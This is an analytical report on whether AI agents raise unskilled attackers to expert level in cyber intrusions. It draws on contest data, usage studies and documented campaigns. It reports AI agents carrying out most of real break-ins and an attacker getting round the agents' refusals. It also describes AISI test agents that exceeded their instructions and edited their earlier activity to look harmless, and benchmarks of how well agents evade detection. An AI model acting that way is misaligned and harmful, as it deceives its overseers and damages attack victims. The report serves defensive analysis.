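Researchers can measure a gain from AI as a proportion (how many times as much someone achieves), as an absolute amount (how much more they achieve), or by whether they can now do something they couldn't do before. Who gains most can depend on the measure, as an invented example shows. Suppose a test has 100 practice systems, 60 easy and 40 hard, and three people attempt all of them with and without AI.

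| | Breaks into without AI | Breaks into with AI | Proportion | Extra systems | Anything new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 4 easy | 16 easy | 4 times | 12 | No |
| Technical user | 30 easy | 40 easy, 5 hard | 1.5 times | 15 | Hard systems |
| Expert | 50 easy, 10 hard | 60 easy, 25 hard | 1.4 times | 25 | No |

The novice has the largest proportional gain and the expert has the largest increase in break-ins, but only the technical user can do something new. Proportional gains look larger for people who start low, and they can't be calculated for someone who starts from zero, which is the case that matters to the strong form of the tacit knowledge claim. The number of extra break-ins is probably more useful to defenders, but the total depends on how many people of each kind there are. A hundred such novices would break into 1,200 more systems in total, while one expert would break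 into 25 more.

"Something new" is also ambiguous. It can mean new to the attacker, as when a novice breaks into a hard system that experts could already break into, or new to everyone, which an expert with AI might achieve.

In RAND's human trial, novices apparently gained more than technical participants in absolute terms on the easiest chain, but neither group gained much by the third measure.

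### Teams with and without AI

Much of the evidence that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts comes from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests and sells security training. In November 2025 it held NeuroGrid, a 72-hour capture-the-flag contest with 36 challenges, and compared 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams. According to Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, the AI teams' overall solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams. The ratio fell to 2.84 in the top quarter of the rankings, 2.3 in the top tenth and 1.69 in the top 5 per cent.

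Some of that decline is arithmetic, because no team can solve more than 36 challenges. If the best human teams solved 60 per cent of them, AI teams could solve at most 1.67 times as many. The absolute gain can also be larger at the top even though the ratio is lower. If elite human teams solved 40 per cent of the challenges, solving 1.69 times as many would add 28 percentage points. If average human teams solved 8 per cent, solving 3.2 times as many would add only 18 points.

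The 3.2 figure also depends on how Hack The Box calculated it. The company averaged the ratio of AI to human solve rates across challenges, so a challenge that 1 per cent of human teams and 6 per cent of AI teams solved would add a ratio of six to the average. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams solved 27 per cent of the challenges and human teams 16 per cent, a ratio of only about 1.7. More than half of the human teams and roughly a quarter of the AI teams solved nothing, and some of these teams may hardly have tried.

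Whether AI made a bigger difference on the "very easy" or the "easy" challenges depends on the measure. AI teams solved 42.6 per cent of the very easy challenges, and human teams solved 19.1 per cent. On the easy ones, AI teams solved 20.1 per cent and human teams 5.9 per cent. The gap in percentage points was larger on the very easy challenges (about 24 against 14), but the ratio was larger on the easy ones (3.4 against 2.2).

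In the contest, AI seems to have mostly helped weak teams solve more challenges and strong teams work faster. Comparing median solve times, Hack The Box found that AI teams were 43 per cent faster than human teams overall and about four times as fast in the top 5 per cent. IT Brief New Zealand reports that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5 per cent slower than comparable human teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops. Help Net Security reports that AI teams were marginally slower on average, which is hard to reconcile with the 43 per cent figure unless it used a different kind of average. All these speed figures cover only teams that solved a challenge, so they have the same weakness as RAND's comparison of finishers.

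The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. Three challenges were not solved by any AI team. This is some evidence that the best people could still do things that agents and their supervisors could not. But there were 958 human teams and only 120 AI teams, and the best team will usually come from the larger group if the two groups are equally good. The models are also a year old. Tang and colleagues found that, even with models of about that age, the best agent working alone in the university contest they studied would have come second among the human teams, for less than $100 in fees.

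### The teams that chose AI

The NeuroGrid teams chose for themselves whether to use AI. Those that set up an agent were probably keener and more technically able than the others, and might have done better anyway. This bias is likely to inflate the 3.2 more than the 1.69, because nearly every team near the top is keen and able. If so, the gap between the two figures overstates how much more AI helped the weaker teams. Some members of the human-only teams may also have quietly asked a chatbot for help, which would hide part of AI's effect.

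Hack The Box's 2026 contest for company security teams gives a better idea of who uses agents. Its report, *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, counts 93 agent accounts on 54 teams. Seventeen of the top 25 teams used agents, but only 16 of the next 75 did. Agents made up 2.7 per cent of accounts and earned 4.6 per cent of the points. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* points out that agents were most common among the teams that needed help least.

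Agents may have lifted those teams to the top, or strong teams may be quicker to adopt new tools. Hack The Box acknowledges that the association between using agents and ranking highly doesn't prove agents improved anyone's performance. Fifteen teams completed every challenge in 2026, compared with three in 2025 and two in 2024. AI may well be part of the reason for the increase, but the challenges, the competitors and their other tools also changed from year to year.

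The company concludes that AI makes experienced people more valuable. It makes money by training such people, so it has a financial interest in this conclusion, though that doesn't make it wrong. Evidence from real attacks has the same self-selection problem, because attackers also choose whether to use AI.

### What a person adds when an agent does the work

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks more closely at what expertise contributes, using about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 in Claude Code, the program RAND used for its agents. The study covers ordinary use, such as writing software and analysing data, rather than cyber attacks in particular. Claude read each transcript and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task. An accountant who had never programmed in Python could count as an expert if she told Claude exactly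 which accounting rules the program had to enforce.

A novice's instruction typically set off about 5 actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's set off 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this difference seems to come from experts bringing different work. Each step up the five-point scale of expertise added 9 per cent to the actions and 13 per cent to the output, after allowing for the kind of task, its value, the user's occupation, the month and the model. From novice to expert, that compounds to about 1.4 times the actions and 1.6 times the output.

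Experts also succeeded more often. Novices reached verified success in 15 per cent of their sessions, meaning that Claude judged the session successful and found solid evidence, such as software passing its tests. Intermediate users and above did so in 28 to 33 per cent. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19 per cent of the time, against 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. Most of the benefit came from a working knowledge of the subject, and deep expertise added little more.

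Knowing how to program mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for everyone else. If the same holds for crime, someone who understands how a business handles its payments but can't write a program might gain a lot from an agent.

These results have a circularity problem because Claude judged expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice. Experts may also be more likely to run tests, which produce the evidence needed to verify success. The gap was much smaller when partial success also counted, with novices at 77 per cent and the other groups at 91 or 92.

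More importantly, the study has no sessions without AI, so it shows that experts do better than novices with Claude Code, but not that they gain more from it. A novice who could not have written a program alone and now succeeds 15 per cent of the time may have gained more than an expert who would have finished it without AI.

Practice with AI may make up for some missing expertise. In the contest that Tang and colleagues studied, 64 per cent of participants with little security knowledge but a lot of AI experience achieved intermediate or high scores, while 85 per cent of those who lacked both solved at most one challenge. Only 22 participants had little security knowledge, so these percentages come from very small groups. They measured AI experience by asking people how many security challenges they had solved with AI, and anyone who had solved more than five had probably learned something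 about security by doing so.

### Records in code-breaking

In September 2026, two people used coding agents to do something no one had done before. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two primes that were multiplied to make a very large number. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such numbers as a challenge. The record stood at 250 digits from 2020, when a team factored a number of that length using tens of thousands of machines over a few months (Schneier on Security, *RSA-250 Factored*, 2020).

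On 3 September Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced the factors of RSA-260, a 260-digit number. According to *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, kjfriedo's Slovak summary of Lu's write-up, Lu used a known algorithm and existing open-source software, and moved the heaviest calculations to graphics processors (GPUs). Cognition's Devin agents helped write and speed up the code, tune its settings and organise the computing. The main run took about two weeks and would have cost roughly $414,000 at the prices Lu assumed. He estimated that he had cut the cost of the most expensive stage about tenfold.

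Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude to factor the 270-digit RSA-896. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes a similar method, in which Claude adapted existing software to run on GPUs. The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, roughly twice the computing Lu used. Weis used idle GPUs, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

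Lu already had experience of this kind of work, having found a factor of a number with more than 25 million digits in 2019, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*. The records therefore fit the idea that AI lets specialists do more. But few people have hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of computing to spend on a puzzle, and Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the 2020 team, told the magazine that RSA-260 was "certainly feasible". Money and hardware may explain as much of the result as expertise does. Nobody tested how far a novice would get with the same agents and machines.

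The records don't threaten the encryption that most people use. John D. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that a 2,048-bit key, today's recommended minimum, would take roughly ten billion times as much effort to break as RSA-260.

Another result from 2026 suggests that getting further with AI doesn't always require a specialist. Anthropic reported that a researcher working with Mythos Preview had found an attack that halved the effective key size of HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. According to *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, a LessWrong post, the person running the experiment had no particularly relevant expertise in cryptography and contributed only project management. That person was hardly a novice in the sense that matters here, since managing agents at an AI company takes some technical skill, but the specialist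 knowledge seems to have come from the model.

### Why the answer should change over time

Agents will probably first increase the value of expertise and then reduce it. As a simple model, suppose that the agent never fails at its share of the work, and that an attack succeeds only if the person gets every remaining decision right. Suppose also that a novice gets each decision right 70 per cent of the time and an expert 95 per cent.

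| Decisions left to the person | Novice succeeds | Expert succeeds | Expert's lead in points | Expert's lead as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 36% | 36 | about 450 |
| 10 | 3% | 60% | 57 | 21 |
| 5 | 17% | 77% | 61 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 49% | 90% | 41 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 70% | 95% | 25 | 1.4 |

As the number of decisions falls from 20 to 5, the expert's chance of success rises by 42 percentage points and the novice's by 17. From 5 to 1, the expert's rises by 18 points and the novice's by 53. The ratio of the expert's chance to the novice's shrinks throughout. A study of early agents could therefore correctly find that experts gain more, and a study of later agents could correctly find that novices do.

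For some tasks, an expert already has little to add, as when Sperisen and colleagues ran agents on RAND's challenges with simple prompts. In Anthropic's ordinary sessions, people still made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it.

The model leaves out some things that favour experts. The last decisions left to people may be the hardest, such as which target is worth attacking or whether a result is real, and a novice might get far fewer than 70 per cent of those right. An expert can also check several agents' work at once, so he may still manage more attacks than a novice even when he is no more likely to succeed at any one of them. But once an agent's judgement is better than an expert's, the expert may do worse by interfering.

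Anthropic suggests tracking whether the returns to expertise fall over time, which would indicate that models were beginning to supply the judgement that users now bring. That is worth doing, but the returns could also fall because of changes in who uses the program and what they use it for.

A randomised trial could separate these explanations. Researchers would first test the security skill of novices, technical users and experts rather than rely on self-reports. They would randomly assign people in each group to work without AI, with a chatbot or with an agent, on the same cyber ranges. Some ranges should be too hard for experts without AI, so that experts have room to improve. The researchers should also run the agent alone with a short standard instruction. If experts with an agent did no better than novices with one, and neither did better than the agent alone, expertise would no longer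 be improving results on those tasks.

Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would show whether the experts' lead first widened and then closed. Each trial should also record how long each person takes and how many targets they handle, because success rates alone would miss experts who do more. Ranges with active defenders would be even more informative, but Sperisen and colleagues warn that these are much more expensive to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

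The main difficulty in testing whether AI helps novices more than experts would be finding enough experts. A trial that tested each person once could need nearly 200 people in each of four groups (novices and experts, with and without AI), including almost 400 experts, to reliably detect that AI helped novices 20 percentage points more. Giving each person many tasks, with AI on a random half of them, would considerably reduce the number needed, because researchers could compare each person's results with and without AI. People might learn from the AI and use what they learned on the tasks without it, so the researchers would have to vary the task order and check whether it affected the results.

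## What do real attacks show about the skill of the people behind them?

Investigators have to infer what attackers knew from the traces they left. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 are good evidence that agents now do much of the work in real intrusions, but much weaker evidence that people who could not attack before are now doing so. Only one case documents such a person in any detail.

### Two campaigns in 2025

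In August 2025 Anthropic described an extortion campaign that a single actor had run with Claude Code. The agent scanned thousands of corporate remote-access gateways and picked out vulnerable ones. It kept track of stolen passwords, moved through victims' networks and analysed the stolen data to improve the extortion.

The actor does not seem to be a beginner. In one of Anthropic's examples, the actor gave the agent access details and asked it to break in with them, so the access came from elsewhere, perhaps from a criminal who sells it. The actor also knew how to carry out extortion, which WannaCry's makers did badly, but this is little evidence of technical skill. The most cautious interpretation is that one criminal did work that would once have taken several.

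In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, which it attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. The agent carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation independently, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

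If staff time was the group's only limit, handing over that much work would let the same people attack five to ten times as many targets. But people may have kept the hardest decisions for themselves, so the share of the work they handed over may overstate the share of the skill. A state-sponsored group presumably had trained staff already, so the campaign shows existing attackers getting more done.

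Anthropic has since scored how dangerous the attackers on its platform are. It found that the techniques they asked for distinguished the most dangerous ones. The espionage campaign got the maximum score of 100. It stood out for the software that the group had built around the model to link the stages of an attack, not for the number of techniques it used. As agents take over more of the work, Anthropic expects such software to matter more and attackers' requests to become a weaker sign of how dangerous they are. Building that software takes skill, but once somebody publishes a version, other attackers can download it.

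### The man who breached 14 companies

In June 2026, a friend of the researchers at OALABS (Open Analysis) discovered that an intruder was using their server to attack other people. The friend downloaded the intruder's working directory before cleaning the machine, according to OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. The intruder had been running Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on the server, so the directory held the logs of more than 1,000 sessions, including his instructions and the models' written reasoning.

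The sessions document break-ins at at least 14 companies. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that Claude did almost all the hacking. The attacker often gave only a vague order, and the agent looked for weaknesses, wrote the exploit, checked that it worked and collected the data. It then wrote a report on each successful break-in and estimated the data's value. The two agents raised only ten policy violations, mostly when he wanted to make money from the data, and he got round most of these. There is no confirmation in the logs that he made any money. The known harm is stolen data and passwords, but the victims may have suffered other harm that wasn't logged.

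OALABS inferred that he had little skill partly from his vague instructions, which left the agent to supply the structure and do the technical work. He was also careless. He asked Claude to edit his CV, which contained his full name, and later confirmed his home internet address to it. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

Vague instructions are weak evidence of low skill, because an expert who trusts an agent may not bother to write long ones. The attacker's carelessness about his identity shows that he was bad at avoiding detection, which is a different skill from breaking in. He also had some experience. His directory contained several copies of Claude Code, apparently stolen from other people, and he was working from a server he had no right to use, though an agent may have helped him with that too. The education history in his CV would be better evidence of his skill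 than his instructions, because it concerns what he had learned without the agent.

He may therefore have been a technical user rather than a novice. But he left so much to the agent that he very probably would not have breached 14 companies without it. This is the best-documented case of an agent replacing a criminal's skill.

Early in 2026, Amazon had reported a somewhat similar attacker, who it said had limited technical ability and used AI in a campaign that compromised hundreds of FortiGate firewalls. The CyberWire also reported the campaign. Arete, a company that responds to break-ins, concluded that AI can make attackers more efficient but does not replace technical skill. Amazon and Arete could both be right. If the attacker got into only badly protected devices, AI mainly added speed and persistence to a job that had never needed much skill, and the skill barrier had fallen less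 than the number of devices suggests.

### Three operators in Japan

TrendAI, Trend Micro's enterprise security division, also relied on attackers' mistakes. It analysed three servers that attackers had left exposed, with their tools, target lists, results and command histories still on them. All three were used in attacks on organisations in Japan, described in The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). TrendAI found no evidence that the same person was behind any two of the servers.

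In the first case, an open-source program called CyberStrikeAI divided the attack among 44 agents. Over a short period in October 2026, the agents tested the defences of at least 19 identifiable organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, and wrote a report on each in the same format. The program could also produce fake login pages in Japanese. TrendAI's evidence shows that the agents probed these organisations, but not that they broke into all of them.

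A person led the second campaign, which lasted 24 days in August and September, and used a language model to speed up planning and tool development. One aim was to get large amounts of AI computing cheaply by breaking into other people's AI services. In one intrusion, the attacker took land and commercial records, passwords and email data from a mapping server that still had its default password. The third operator ran at least six campaigns between January and October and used AI only to develop tools and scripts.

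TrendAI called the third operator experienced because the operator had settled habits of automating work and keeping evidence in order. It could judge this because a person had done most of the work. In the first case, the platform produced the orderly files, so an expert and a beginner might have left nearly the same ones. As agents do more of an attack, investigators can learn less from its quality about the person who ordered it. The most useful evidence then becomes that person's own instructions, which OALABS had but most investigators don't.

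The three operators did have similar targets. In TrendAI's words, "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", though attackers can now try thousands at once.

### A marked rise since September

CyberStrikeAI is one of several programs that security testers can use to attack their clients' systems with permission. Criminals and states have adopted these programs too. The best known is ARTEX, which takes directions in ordinary language and has been available for anyone to download since July 2026. The FBI warned in November that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it, and that some intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

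The security company Check Point examined criminals' installations of ARTEX, which recorded their goals, their choice of models and each step the agents took. *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that in one campaign the agents produced more than 400,000 messages about 292 targets, and that the attacker sent no instructions after set-up. The agents also made mistakes, and ordinary security practice could still keep companies safe.

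On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) attributes the rise to security-testing frameworks that attackers have repurposed, cheap and capable open models, and illegal resellers of access to other models. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. Some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later activity by agents or people, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026).

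The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses were new, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker nothing he didn't already have. Yet it also credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability", because they work fast, search exhaustively, learn from failure and cost little to run. Both statements can be true, since having the tools is different from knowing how to use them. A practised attacker could already use the tools and gains mostly speed, while someone who had never learned to use them gets that skill from the framework. The NCSC's observations are consistent with either kind of attacker, or both.

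Part of the rise may be due to better recognition. The NCSC says the frameworks make a lot of noise and are easy to detect, and organisations learned what to look for from warnings about ARTEX in November. But ARTEX did not exist before the summer, so much of the increase is probably real.

The most prominent victim so far is the European Commission, which detected the first signs of an attack on 22 October. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, reports that the attack disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and other personnel services for more than ten days. The Commission took several services offline as a precaution, which may have caused some of the disruption. The Commission knew of no ransom demand. A few days after confirming the attack, it warned users of its EU Academy website that names and email addresses had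 leaked (ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026)).

The Commission confirmed only that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool. POLITICO reported that CERT-EU, the agency that protects EU institutions' computers, had identified the tool as ARTEX. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026), the EU had not previously reported an attack with an AI tool, and the official who confirmed this one did not say who was responsible. A prominent victim is no evidence that the attacker was skilled, since an agent working through a long list of targets may find a weak server at the Commission as easily as at a small shop.

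### The PHP flaws

If agents had already given every beginner an expert's skill, October 2026 should have been much worse. PHP, a programming language, runs on some 70 per cent of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, recounts that researchers found several bugs in it in 2024 but could not exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 a team at the security research group Calif used AI in developing working exploits. Large hosting companies got the fixes before their public release on 21 October. The two flaws became known as PHP2Shell, and many people in security expected mass break-ins.

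Attackers first tried to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws on 17 October, four days before the public release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. Germany's cyber agency said the flaws were harder to exploit than expected (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*).

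On 24 October, decoy servers belonging to Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, recorded successful attacks. Marcus Hutchins, who had stopped WannaCry, called this the best confirmation he had seen. But Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*, notes that the decoys' set-up favoured the attackers, so their success there is weak evidence about other servers. The American cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed on 26 October that attackers were exploiting both flaws, but it named no victims, and mass exploitation had still not appeared.

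Later claims were more serious and concerned skilled attackers. Dream, an Israeli security company, said that a suspected China-linked actor had taken control of 25 servers on 25 October, including three in a network affiliated with the American government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes how the attacker narrowed about 19,000 firewalls to 240 suitable targets and succeeded against roughly one in ten of them. Dream recovered an exploit that matched no public one and seemed to be made for that particular firewall. It inferred the use of AI from a copy of Claude Code on the attacker's server, an AI attack platform set up to use Chinese models, and the uniform style of nearly 40 scripts. If Dream is right, AI helped someone who knew which systems to attack and could test an exploit in a laboratory first.

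Another company, CYFIRMA, reported a suspected North Korean campaign that probed 216 hosts slowly enough to avoid setting off alarms. The campaign was quieter than the noisy frameworks the NCSC described, but the attackers could still have used AI.

Ordinary attackers seem to have had much less success. In late October the security analyst Sanabria wrote that none of the public exploits appeared to work, and that Calif and another firm, Trail of Bits, had working ones but had not released them. WannaCry's makers had borrowed a finished exploit, but nobody could do that here. Millions of attempts therefore produced very few known successes, even though agents that could write exploits were widely available.

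Skill is only one explanation. Safeguards may have kept attackers away from the best models, and the advance repairs protected many of the largest targets. Some successful attacks may also have gone unnoticed. Whittaker concluded on 30 October that the world had largely avoided mass break-ins, partly by luck, but that millions of websites and servers remained unrepaired. By 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction. The PHP case is evidence against the idea that agents already let beginners easily exploit any newly announced flaw. It is also an example of AI helping experts, since Calif developed exploits for bugs that others had given up on.

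### Which attackers investigators see

The best evidence in these cases exists because someone was careless. OALABS got its logs from a man who kept them on another person's server, and TrendAI got its logs from attackers who left them exposed. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, used attackers' mistakes to build a large collection of their AI logs. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the collection includes logs from hackers of all skill levels, but because it depends on mistakes, it probably has too few from the most skilled.

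The bias could be large. Suppose 500 skilled and 100 unskilled attackers use agents, and investigators recover logs from 1 in 100 of the skilled and 1 in 5 of the unskilled. They would have logs from 5 skilled attackers and 20 unskilled, so four-fifths of their cases would involve unskilled people, who are only a sixth of the attackers.

Investigators also rarely hear about a beginner whose agent fails. The cases therefore overstate how often beginners succeed and can't replace a trial that counts failures.

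AI companies can see only their own users. Anthropic would not have detected either of the 2025 campaigns if the attackers had used an open-weight model on their own computers. Outside researchers who search for particular products have a similar problem. Axios reports that the attackers in the Talos study mostly used closed models, but Talos collected logs left by programs such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, so it would naturally find closed models. Check Point, which looked inside installations of ARTEX, found that criminals often used cheaper Chinese models.

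Most of the investigators also sell security, and a retraction by Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, best illustrates the danger in that. Unit 42 had announced that attackers used the PHP flaws to break into a European government body, and that an AI agent had apparently done the work afterwards. It later said that it could not confirm how they got in (The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026)). It had inferred that an agent was involved partly because the commands separated their output into labelled sections, which a model could easily read, but a person who writes tidy scripts might do the same.

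Unit 42 itself corrected the mistake, so a company's findings can still have value when it has a commercial interest. Anthropic's incentives are mixed, since its reports show both that criminals find its product useful and that the company can catch them. The NCSC has nothing to sell, and its statement is calmer than most vendors'. It emphasizes old weaknesses and familiar fixes.

### New entrants and existing attackers

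| Case | More likely a new entrant or an existing attacker? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign, 2025 | Existing | Arrived with access details and knew how to go about extortion |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Existing | State-sponsored group that built its own software |
| FortiGate campaign, early 2026 | Perhaps new | Amazon judged the attacker's technical ability to be limited |
| 14 companies, June 2026 | New, though probably with some computing skill | Left nearly all the technical work to the agent |
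| Japan, 44 agents | Unknown | The platform produced nearly all the evidence |
| Japan, other two operators | Existing in the third case, probably in the second | Settled working habits; a person led the attack |
| European Commission | Unknown | Nobody has publicly identified the attackers |
| Firewalls attacked through PHP | Existing | Unpublished exploit made for one product |

Existing attackers outnumber new entrants in this table, even though careless beginners should be easier to catch. But eight cases are too few to estimate proportions, and news reports favour large or political attacks, which are more often the work of experienced groups. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without much changing their goals, which roughly matches these cases.

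Existing attackers trying more targets could explain the rise since September. If 100 attackers each go from 3 targets a month to 30, attempts rise from 300 to 3,000. The operator in Check Point's study reached 292 targets in a single campaign. To detect new entrants, investigators would need to count attackers rather than attacks, and find out what those people could do before they had an agent. Police may be best placed to do this because, after an arrest, they can examine a suspect's earlier computers, education and criminal record.

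## What still limits an unskilled attacker who has an agent?

Agents can do much of the technical work of an attack, whoever directs them. An unskilled attacker with an agent may still fail, either because the attack needs know-how that the agent doesn't reliably have, or because the agents he can get are too weak or refuse to help. Agents are now good at finding flaws and moving through networks, two of the six kinds of know-how that attackers may need. There is less evidence on the other four, but a lack of tests doesn't mean that agents are bad at them.

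### Avoiding detection

The agents that beat Zero Energy had no security team to hide from, so, as Thesis9 points out, the result doesn't show whether they could avoid detection or keep their access in a live network. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet the agency's recommended standards. The NCSC also thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks.

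In April, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested attacking agents against an active defender. The attacking agent compromised every machine on an undefended simulated network. When a second agent monitored the network, repaired weaknesses and responded to intrusions, the attacker's success fell to between 0 and 55 per cent. This large drop doesn't measure the attacker's ability to hide, because a defender who repairs a weakness in time can stop an attack without noticing it. The models were older than those that beat Zero Energy, and the defender was also an AI, so the result is only indirect evidence about human security teams. Newer attackers won't necessarily do better, since defenders can use the same improved models.

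*Cybersecurity AI* (2025), an earlier comparison of attacking and defending agents, challenged the claim that AI favours attackers. It found that defenders' results depended heavily on how success was defined. A defender can keep every intruder out of a server by switching it off, but a company needs the server running.

*StealthBench* (July 2026) comes closer to measuring how well agents hide. It scores them on "safe success", which means solving a task without behaviour likely to expose the attack. No model scored above 54 per cent. Skill at breaking in evidently doesn't make an agent discreet. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 solved the most tasks, 103, but came third on safe success because it was so often reckless. The stealthiest model, Trinity, came last on safe success because it solved only 41 per cent of the tasks. However, the judges were other AI models, and their verdicts still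 need checking against human experts and real detection software. The scores therefore measure how conspicuous agents look to a model, not how often a company would catch them.

Automatic defences don't always stop agents. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), agents completed some realistic attack tasks and sometimes got past the protective software on the machines they attacked. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra an evasion score of 52 per cent, which suggests it can sometimes avoid detection, but not reliably.

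Defenders also have to detect an attack early enough to stop it. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) had one AI model imitate five known hacking groups in two cyber ranges while an AI defender watched, and recorded the time from the attacker's first observable action to the first detection. According to the FBI, some recent intruders using ARTEX gained privileged access in less than three hours. A company whose staff read the alerts every morning might detect every attack of that kind, but only after losing its data.

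In July, AISI had to deal with agents in its own cyber tests that had gone beyond their instructions. After someone publicly challenged one of them, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that AISI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July and that the institute isolated the affected systems within about an hour of detecting unusual data transfers. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. This is some evidence that a competent team can catch an agent, but AISI could also stop the agents by ending its own test, which a victim can't do.

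Defenders may also be able to mislead an agent. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (November 2026) describes a system in which an AI plans decoys for a web application before the application goes into use. The system sends all later requests from any visitor it identifies as an attacker to an isolated copy, where even a working exploit can't affect the real application. The researchers compare the defended application with an undefended one to see whether attacks become less successful overall or merely succeed against the copy. Decoys could work especially well against unskilled attackers. If an agent returns with a file of false customer records, an expert may notice something odd about them, but a beginner has little to go on except the agent's report.

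These studies show that agents from the first half of 2026 were often easy to notice, and that an active AI defender could stop many attacks. They don't establish how the newest agents would do against a good human team, but that may not matter much to many attackers. Someone who wants to rob a particular bank has to deal with its security team, but someone who will take any victim can still rob 10 companies if another 90 stop his agent in time. His greater risk may be that the police identify him afterwards, especially if he is as careless with his name as the man who breached 14 companies.

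### Understanding the target

The closest public test of attacks on physical processes is Cooling Tower, the AISI range with industrial control systems. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, so general engineering knowledge is probably not much of an obstacle. The same can't be concluded about local knowledge, because a simulated plant leaves most of it out. An agent's success in the simulation is therefore weak evidence that it could sabotage a real plant, though there is no good evidence that it would fail either.

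The defence think tank RUSI expects that when attackers and defenders have similar AI tools, the advantage will shift to areas where people can still add something, such as niche skills, cyber-physical operations and insiders. That fits the history of Stuxnet, whose makers needed a person inside Natanz. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced a programme for critical infrastructure that sends engineers to the sites it helps, as well as supplying models. Companies send staff to customers for many reasons, but this approach suggests that models alone are not yet enough to secure a plant, even when its staff will answer the defenders' questions.

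The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief*. These attacks could happen without agents learning how power stations work. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, describes the threat as ransomware, and an attacker can lock a power company's office computers without knowing anything about turbines. The company might then shut down its plant as a precaution. A beginner with an agent could cause that kind of disruption long before he could make a centrifuge failure look like an accident.

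Agents do supply some knowledge of business processes. One used stolen data to improve the extortion in the 2025 campaign, and another priced the data taken from the 14 companies. It is unknown whether those prices were realistic, and the man who received them probably couldn't tell.

### Turning access into money or damage

Zero Energy didn't test whether a model would go on to cause damage, but an agent that can break in can probably also delete files.

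It is unclear whether agents can supply the know-how needed to make money from a breach. OALABS found no confirmation that the man who breached 14 companies had earned anything from them, even though he had data to sell and an agent had priced it. The logs don't show why he apparently failed. The agents objected mostly when he wanted to make money from the data, so safeguards may have held him back. He may also have had no buyers, or have been paid somewhere the logs didn't cover. The case of the 2025 extortionist doesn't settle the question either, because he seems to have known the extortion business before he had an agent.

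AISI's ranges test technical attacks, so a perfect score on them doesn't show that a model could get a victim to pay. An agent could probably write a convincing demand and answer a victim's messages in any language. It is less clear whether it could detect a victim's bluff or predict which buyer of stolen data would cheat, and choosing the wrong buyer could cost the attacker the whole sum. No one has measured these abilities, so agents haven't been shown to lack them.

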